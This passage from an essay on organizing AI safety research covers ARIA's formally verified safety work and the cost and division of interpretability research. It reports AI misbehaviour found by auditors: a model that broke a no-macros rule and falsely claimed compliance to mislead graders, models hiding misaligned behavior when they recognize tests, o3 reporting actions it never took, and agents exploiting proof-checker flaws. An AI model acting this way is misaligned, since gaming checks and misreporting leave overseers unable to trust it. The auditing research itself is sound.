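Specialists can build models of different systems separately. In one ARIA project, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Hardly any of that knowledge would help model a power grid, so a central team would gain little by modeling both systems.

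Problems arise where the modeled systems depend on each other. Suppose one group models a power grid and assumes that its control messages always arrive, while another models the telephone network and assumes that it always has electricity. Each group could prove its own system safe, but neither proof would cover a storm that damages both systems and breaks both assumptions at once. Someone has to compare the assumptions and decide which combinations of failures the joint model must include.

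A shared language makes such conflicts easier to find. ARIA wants its theorists to work out how models combine, so that engineers can tell when guarantees about the parts imply a guarantee about the whole. But people who share a language may still all overlook the storm. When a system's parts are closely connected, one group should be responsible for the whole model, even if many others build pieces of it.

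### Who could write the specification

What counts as harm depends on local knowledge and on the people affected. Patients and doctors might accept a risk in a drug trial that nobody would accept in a water supply. ARIA therefore funds research on how groups with different preferences could agree on acceptable risks. Several groups can develop such methods, and each area can write its own first draft of what counts as harm.

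The limits for individual components still have to add up to an acceptable risk for the whole system. If each of five components is allowed a 1 percent chance of causing a serious failure in a year, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 5 percent. To keep the total to no more than 1 percent, the limits have to average 0.2 percent. A component that is especially hard to make safe might get 0.6 percent and the other four 0.1 percent each. Five independent teams would each want the highest limit, so somebody with authority over the whole system must divide the risk among them.

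Outside review is particularly valuable for specifications because the people who write them have trouble seeing their own mistakes. ARIA expects that as AI takes over more of the proof work, people will need to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. A funder could easily divide this review by paying several groups to look for gaps in the same document, because one missed case found by any group shows that the specification needs work.

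### Who could supply the proofs

Finding proofs is the easiest part to spread among independent groups. A proof may take months to find, but software can check it far more quickly, no matter who found it or how. Rival groups can try different methods, and the funder needs only one to succeed. The allocation formula favors many attempts in this situation, which also meets Gross and Sampat's condition that a funder should be able to screen results easily.

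Some guarantees about physical systems work the same way. To show that a machine will settle down after a disturbance, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity like energy that keeps falling until the machine is at rest. Finding one can be extremely difficult, but checking a candidate only requires confirming that the quantity always falls. ARIA hopes that neural networks can learn such functions for systems too complicated to work out by hand, while a small, trusted program checks them.

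ARIA wants its platform to let many AI agents search in parallel, each with its own copy of a shared database that accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof. The agents could then build on one another's results without spreading false ones. Spreading false results was a serious problem in the experiments on cheating. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple argued that proofs are much harder to cheat on than tests. An agent could still prove something true but useless if the specification were weak, or exploit a flaw in the proof checker, as happened with the one the Lean FRO maintains.

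The checker and the format for proofs therefore need one responsible maintainer, plus independent checkers written by other people. The maintainer could be a small team, since the software everyone has to trust should be as short as possible. ARIA had planned to have the £18 million nonprofit maintain its platform. In May 2026 it still listed maintenance, standards and governance after the program ends among its open questions.

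## Interpretability research at large scale

Software can quickly check a mathematical proof, but nobody has a comparable test for an explanation of how a neural network works, so interpretability researchers have to check theirs by running more experiments on the network. Those experiments are often cheap. Most of the expense comes earlier, from training the tools that break the network's activity into parts people can read.

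### What each part of the work costs

The table's figures for recording come from Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026). The figures for training decomposition tools come from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The figures for written descriptions come from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour, and a token is a word or part of a word.

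| Part | Computing power | Engineering | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a model's activity | 480 GPU-hours for 3 billion tokens, from one layer of a trillion-parameter model | Modifying the software that runs the model | Model weights |
| Training a decomposition tool | 210 GPU-hours for a 2-billion-parameter model; 3,844 for a 9-billion-parameter model | Spreading the training over many chips | Recorded activity |
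| Tracing a circuit | Small once the tool exists | Software to simplify and display the result | Weights and the trained tool |
| Labeling or describing | 576 GPU-hours to train a describer for a 27-billion-parameter model, then about 500 tokens per description | Setting up a second language model to do the reading | Recorded activity |
| Checking an explanation | Extra runs of the model | Designing tests that the explanation could fail | Ability to change the model's internal activity |
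| Auditing before release | No published total | Fitting the work into a release schedule | Unreleased weights, often training data |

Goodfire recorded data from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model so large that one copy needs eight chips. Running ten copies produced 33 terabytes of data in six hours. A simpler method would have taken close to a week on the same hardware, so for this step a few good engineers saved as much time as adding many more chips would have.

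The best-known decomposition tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a dictionary method that represents a network's activity as a combination of a few features. A *transcoder* imitates what a component computes, which makes it easier to see how one feature affects another. The estimates in the table are for *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features can affect every later layer.

Ameisen and colleagues also trained a cross-layer transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, but did not publish the cost. The transcoder had six times as many features as their example for the 9-billion-parameter model and was trained on just over five times as much text. If the two models had the same shape, the run would have taken about 123,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $370,000 at $3 an hour. Haiku's size isn't public, so the real cost could be much higher. A large grant could pay for one run on that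 scale, and $370,000 is less than the average Alignment Project award. But the grant would also have to cover engineers and failed runs, and it would not give researchers access to Haiku's weights.

To trace a circuit, researchers run a prompt and work backward from the output, calculating how much each active feature contributed to later ones. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of features and other nodes about tenfold while losing only a fifth of the explained influence. Researchers often still have to read hundreds of nodes.

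The transcoder is an imperfect copy of the model. On a small test model, the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. Researchers correct the error for each prompt they study so that the outputs match exactly, but the copy may still compute them differently. To check, they strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether later features change as the circuit predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that they generally did, with some deviations.

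Features also need labels. A person or a language model usually reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and works out what they have in common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' *natural language autoencoder* skips this step. One copy of the model describes a piece of the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

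These descriptions are easy to read but take a lot of computation to produce. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. The descriptions also contain false details. One might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The researchers put more trust in broad themes that recur across many tokens.

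An audit before release needs the most access. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested the model had decided the user was really a Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. An outside group with only the finished model could have formed the same suspicion but couldn't have searched the training data to confirm it.

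### What the company teams have built

In 2024 Anthropic's team extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, describes features for deception, errors in code and the Golden Gate Bridge, and shows that changing their strength could steer the model. This established that the dictionary method worked on more than toy networks. The 2025 work on Haiku then traced how features combine to produce an answer. The paper had 27 authors, who also thanked Anthropic's systems, security and model-training teams.

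By 2026 Anthropic was using these methods in release decisions. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros, then added a line to its program stating that it hadn't used any. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model meant to mislead whoever graded the work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found signs of suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts, compared with 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions. On seven of those ten evaluations, the model never mentioned the suspicion.

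The same team tested its new tool, the natural language autoencoder, against its old one, the sparse autoencoder. AI auditors investigated a version of Haiku that researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the scoring of its answers. Auditors with the natural language autoencoder could find the cause without seeing any training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still includes new work on sparse autoencoders from the company's Fellows Program, which brings in outside researchers.

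Google DeepMind has concentrated on tools that anyone can use. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released sparse autoencoders for the company's open Gemma 2 models, noting that the cost of training a full set had limited research outside industry. Its successor, released in December 2025, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025), at least 37 times as many as the largest of those models has.

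Even Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. The number of parameters in these tools grows with the square of the model's number of layers, so doubling the layers roughly quadruples their size. The technical paper has six authors. This work seems to require scale mostly in computing power, storage and the surrounding engineering support, and a fairly small team can direct it.

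### What outsiders did with the released tools

In 2025, Anthropic Fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote an open-source library for tracing circuits. According to Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing*, the library's graphs for Gemma used transcoders from Google DeepMind's first release, and Decode Research added the library to Neuronpedia, its public website for exploring models. Users can trace circuits there without writing code or owning an AI chip. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues then brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Decode and the nonprofit EleutherAI to replicate and extend the work.

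Outsiders have also reproduced company results on open models. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reproduced the main findings from a method for comparing a model before and after further training. It used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, so it confirmed the method only at a small scale and not on the company's own models.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* notes that the team had already given basic work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Outside groups can still use the released tools.

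### Ideas and corrections from small groups

Circuit tracing is a good example of an idea that started small. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a way to trace circuits with transcoders and tested it on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues say the core logic of their own graphs is essentially the same, extended to features that span several layers. The idea did not come from complete outsiders, though, because one of the 2024 paper's three authors was Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

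Natural language autoencoders have a similar history. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original method as an Anthropic Fellow, and a larger team scaled it up. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, and Chalnev independently built a closely related system at about the same time as Anthropic. The idea did not require a large team, but testing it on Opus 4.6 required Anthropic's help. A few people can clearly start new methods in this field, whether or not small teams are generally more disruptive.

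Corrections are harder to confirm. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, from a small group that included participants in a research training program, argues that these transcoders can hide steps in a model's computation. When a model solves a problem in two stages, a transcoder feature that can affect every later layer may produce the final result directly, and training rewards this because it uses fewer active features. The transcoder's copy of the model then gives the right answer but leaves out the middle stage. This is a specific flaw in a large team's method, and one of that team's leaders, Joshua Batson, gave the group feedback. But the group was still adding cases to support a general claim, and Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that the copy might use different mechanisms from the original model.

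The nonprofit Transluce challenged the need for expensive decomposition tools. In comments on Transluce's fundraising page, Nanda credited it with arguing that circuit tracing works well with a network's own neurons. If this holds widely, much of the cost in the table is unnecessary for circuit tracing. Ameisen and colleagues had also expected useful results from plain neurons, so Transluce's approach is better described as a cheaper alternative than as a refutation.

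A third apparent correction is weak. In 2026 Anthropic published the J-lens, which reads unspoken concepts from a model's internal activity. *J-Lens*, an outside test, compared it with an older method on two small versions of GPT-2 and found that the older method did better in 33 of 34 layers. This result is a useful warning to people who want to use the lens on small, old models, but it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's results on much larger models are wrong.

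The clearest reversals have come from the large teams. Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than it had predicted on several practical tasks, and Anthropic reported that they failed in its auditing test. Both had the computing power to run the comparisons on large models. Outside critics can point out a flaw in the reasoning more easily than they can show how much it matters at full scale.

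### Organizations between companies and grantees

Northeastern University leads the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), shared infrastructure for this research, with $9 million from the National Science Foundation. NDIF runs large open models on central computers. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary laptop, specifying which internal activity to record or change, and NDIF runs it and returns the result. Commercial services normally return only a model's output, which isn't enough to trace or check a circuit.

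Sharing saves money because most groups don't use a model around the clock. Keeping one copy of a model like Kimi K2 Thinking loaded for a year takes about 70,000 GPU-hours, or $210,000 at $3 an hour. Twenty groups that each need it for a few hours a week could use the same copy. NDIF centralizes the equipment but leaves the groups to choose their own research questions. However, it can't offer companies' unreleased models.

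Transluce, which launched in October 2024, builds AI tools for overseeing other AI systems. It sought $11 million for one year, a larger budget than a typical focused research organization's, although Transluce has a broader aim and no fixed end date. It planned to spend 60 percent of new funding on expanding its research, including ten times as much computing power. It earns about a fifth of its income and raises the rest from donors.

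More than 25 organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have used Docent, Transluce's software for analyzing the behavior of AI agents. Transluce also tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release and found that it often generated reports of actions it hadn't taken. The test shows that an independent team can do some auditing when a company gives it access. But Docent and the o3 test dealt mainly with behavior, so they are weaker evidence that outsiders can examine an unreleased model's internals.

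Goodfire, a company with far more money, raised $50 million in 2025 from investors that included Anthropic (Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*) and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). The two rounds total more than twice the main alignment grant programs combined. Investors will evidently fund interpretability when they expect it to lead to products.

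Goodfire reports that it halved one language model's rate of invented facts and, by studying another company's model, found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. It has also released sparse autoencoders for large open models, including the 671-billion-parameter R1 (Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*). These cover much larger models than Gemma Scope 2 does, but far fewer layers. In June 2026 Goodfire published research on predicting what a model will learn from its training data and on detecting when a model suspects it is being tested, which matters directly for alignment. A company that depends on customers may still neglect safety questions that customers won't pay to answer, but a donor-funded group like Transluce can take these up.

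### Whether the field has a definite goal

A mission team needs a clear goal, but interpretability researchers disagree about what the goal should be. Nanda (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead work on specific safety problems and measure progress with *proxy tasks*, which are tests on current models that stand in for a goal researchers can't test yet.

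Nanda's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misaligned behavior in safety tests, but it had become good at recognizing the tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that represented this recognition and subtracted it. Misaligned behavior then appeared about 8 percent of the time. This simple method did not require understanding the whole network, and sparse autoencoders did not outperform it.

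His team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to make them reconstruct a model's activity more accurately. It concluded that reconstruction accuracy had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful. When the team tried them on practical tasks, it found that they were good at uncovering things nobody had thought to look for, but that simpler methods worked better once researchers knew what they wanted to find. The team now tries to learn within two weeks whether an approach is working. That makes it easier to stop a failing project, but it could also end a slow one that would have succeeded.

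Leo Gao of OpenAI, giving his personal view, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still aim to understand networks fully, because alignment methods that work for unknown reasons may stop working on future systems without warning. He thinks researchers can measure progress by replacing a network's real activity with the activity their explanation predicts, or by disabling everything outside a circuit, and then checking whether the network still performs well. He says every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind.

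As evidence of progress, Gao cites a well-known 2022 circuit that involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and says his team can now explain similarly complex behavior with about six channels and neurons. The comparison overstates the progress, as he partly concedes, because his team trained new models to be simple instead of explaining existing ones.

One commenter objected that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Even to answer one question perfectly, researchers would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network could overturn the answer. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the benefits justify the attempt.

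*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from Transluce, proposes a third aim. Researchers would train AI assistants to predict a model's behavior from its internal activity. The assistants would have to pass their information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. This gives a team a score that more data and computing power can improve, so it would suit a directed effort. But an assistant can predict well and still explain badly, and a fluent explanation can easily mislead, as the false details in natural language autoencoders' descriptions show.

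The argument continued in 2026. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that practical tests favor whichever method beats a simple baseline, even if it doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, is closer to Nanda's position and favors judging the research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible.

"Understand neural networks" is too vague a goal for a mission team, but several smaller goals are definite enough. Gao suggests a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series. A funder could set a limit in advance on how much performance the model may lose when explanations replace its parts. Another team could aim to find hidden objectives in models prepared by outsiders. Success at either would not show whether the method works on frontier models, so these are goals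 for one stage of the research rather than for the whole field.

A single team for the whole field would have to choose between these aims now, and would risk repeating the Human Brain Project's mistake of committing to an approach before scientists agreed on how to judge it. Nanda could redirect his team quickly because it had one leader, and the field lost little diversity because OpenAI, Anthropic and others kept working on different approaches. Even the field's list of open problems, by Sharkey and colleagues, had authors from more than a dozen organizations.

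### Who could do each part

Training a comprehensive set of decomposition tools suits one well-equipped team because the output is easy to specify, the engineering is difficult, and anyone can copy the finished files at almost no cost. Suppose a set costs $400,000 and a study that uses it costs $50,000. With $4 million, a funder could pay for eight groups that each train their own set and run one study, or for one shared set and 72 studies. If each study independently has a 5 percent chance of an important discovery, sharing raises the chance of at least one such discovery from 34 to 98 percent.

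The studies would also share any gaps in the tools. Suppose each set of tools has a 40 percent chance of missing the features that matter, and that studies using a set that misses them cannot succeed. The chance of at least one success then falls to 22 percent for the eight separate groups and 59 percent for the 72 studies. If the funder buys two sets whose gaps are unrelated and divides 64 studies between them, the chance is 73 percent. Shared infrastructure makes many small attempts affordable, but a funder should pay for more than one version and have them made in different ways, since two sets made the same way would probably have many of the same gaps.

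Once the tools exist, grants are a good way to fund tracing, labeling and checking. The work divides naturally by behavior and by model, and one group's explanation of a circuit is useful even if another group fails. Independent groups are also more likely to question a method than the inventors who spent years developing it. Funders need a way to tell which explanations are right. Schmidt Sciences has planned a contest for academic and nonprofit groups in which one set of teams tries to detect deceptive behavior that it doesn't know about in advance. A merely plausible explanation is less likely to pass a blind test like this than to pass ordinary peer review.

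Shared websites can also keep independent groups from repeating one another's work. In a discussion of *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, one researcher planned to train J-lenses for several models and hoped that Neuronpedia would host some. Another replied that Neuronpedia had already done it.

Only a team inside the company, or one with equivalent access, can audit a new model before release, because the weights are secret and the time is short. Shared infrastructure for open models doesn't change that, but it lets outsiders develop and criticize the methods beforehand, so that company auditors rely less on tools that only their colleagues have tested. A government institute with early access to models could also let several outside groups examine the same unreleased model under its security rules.
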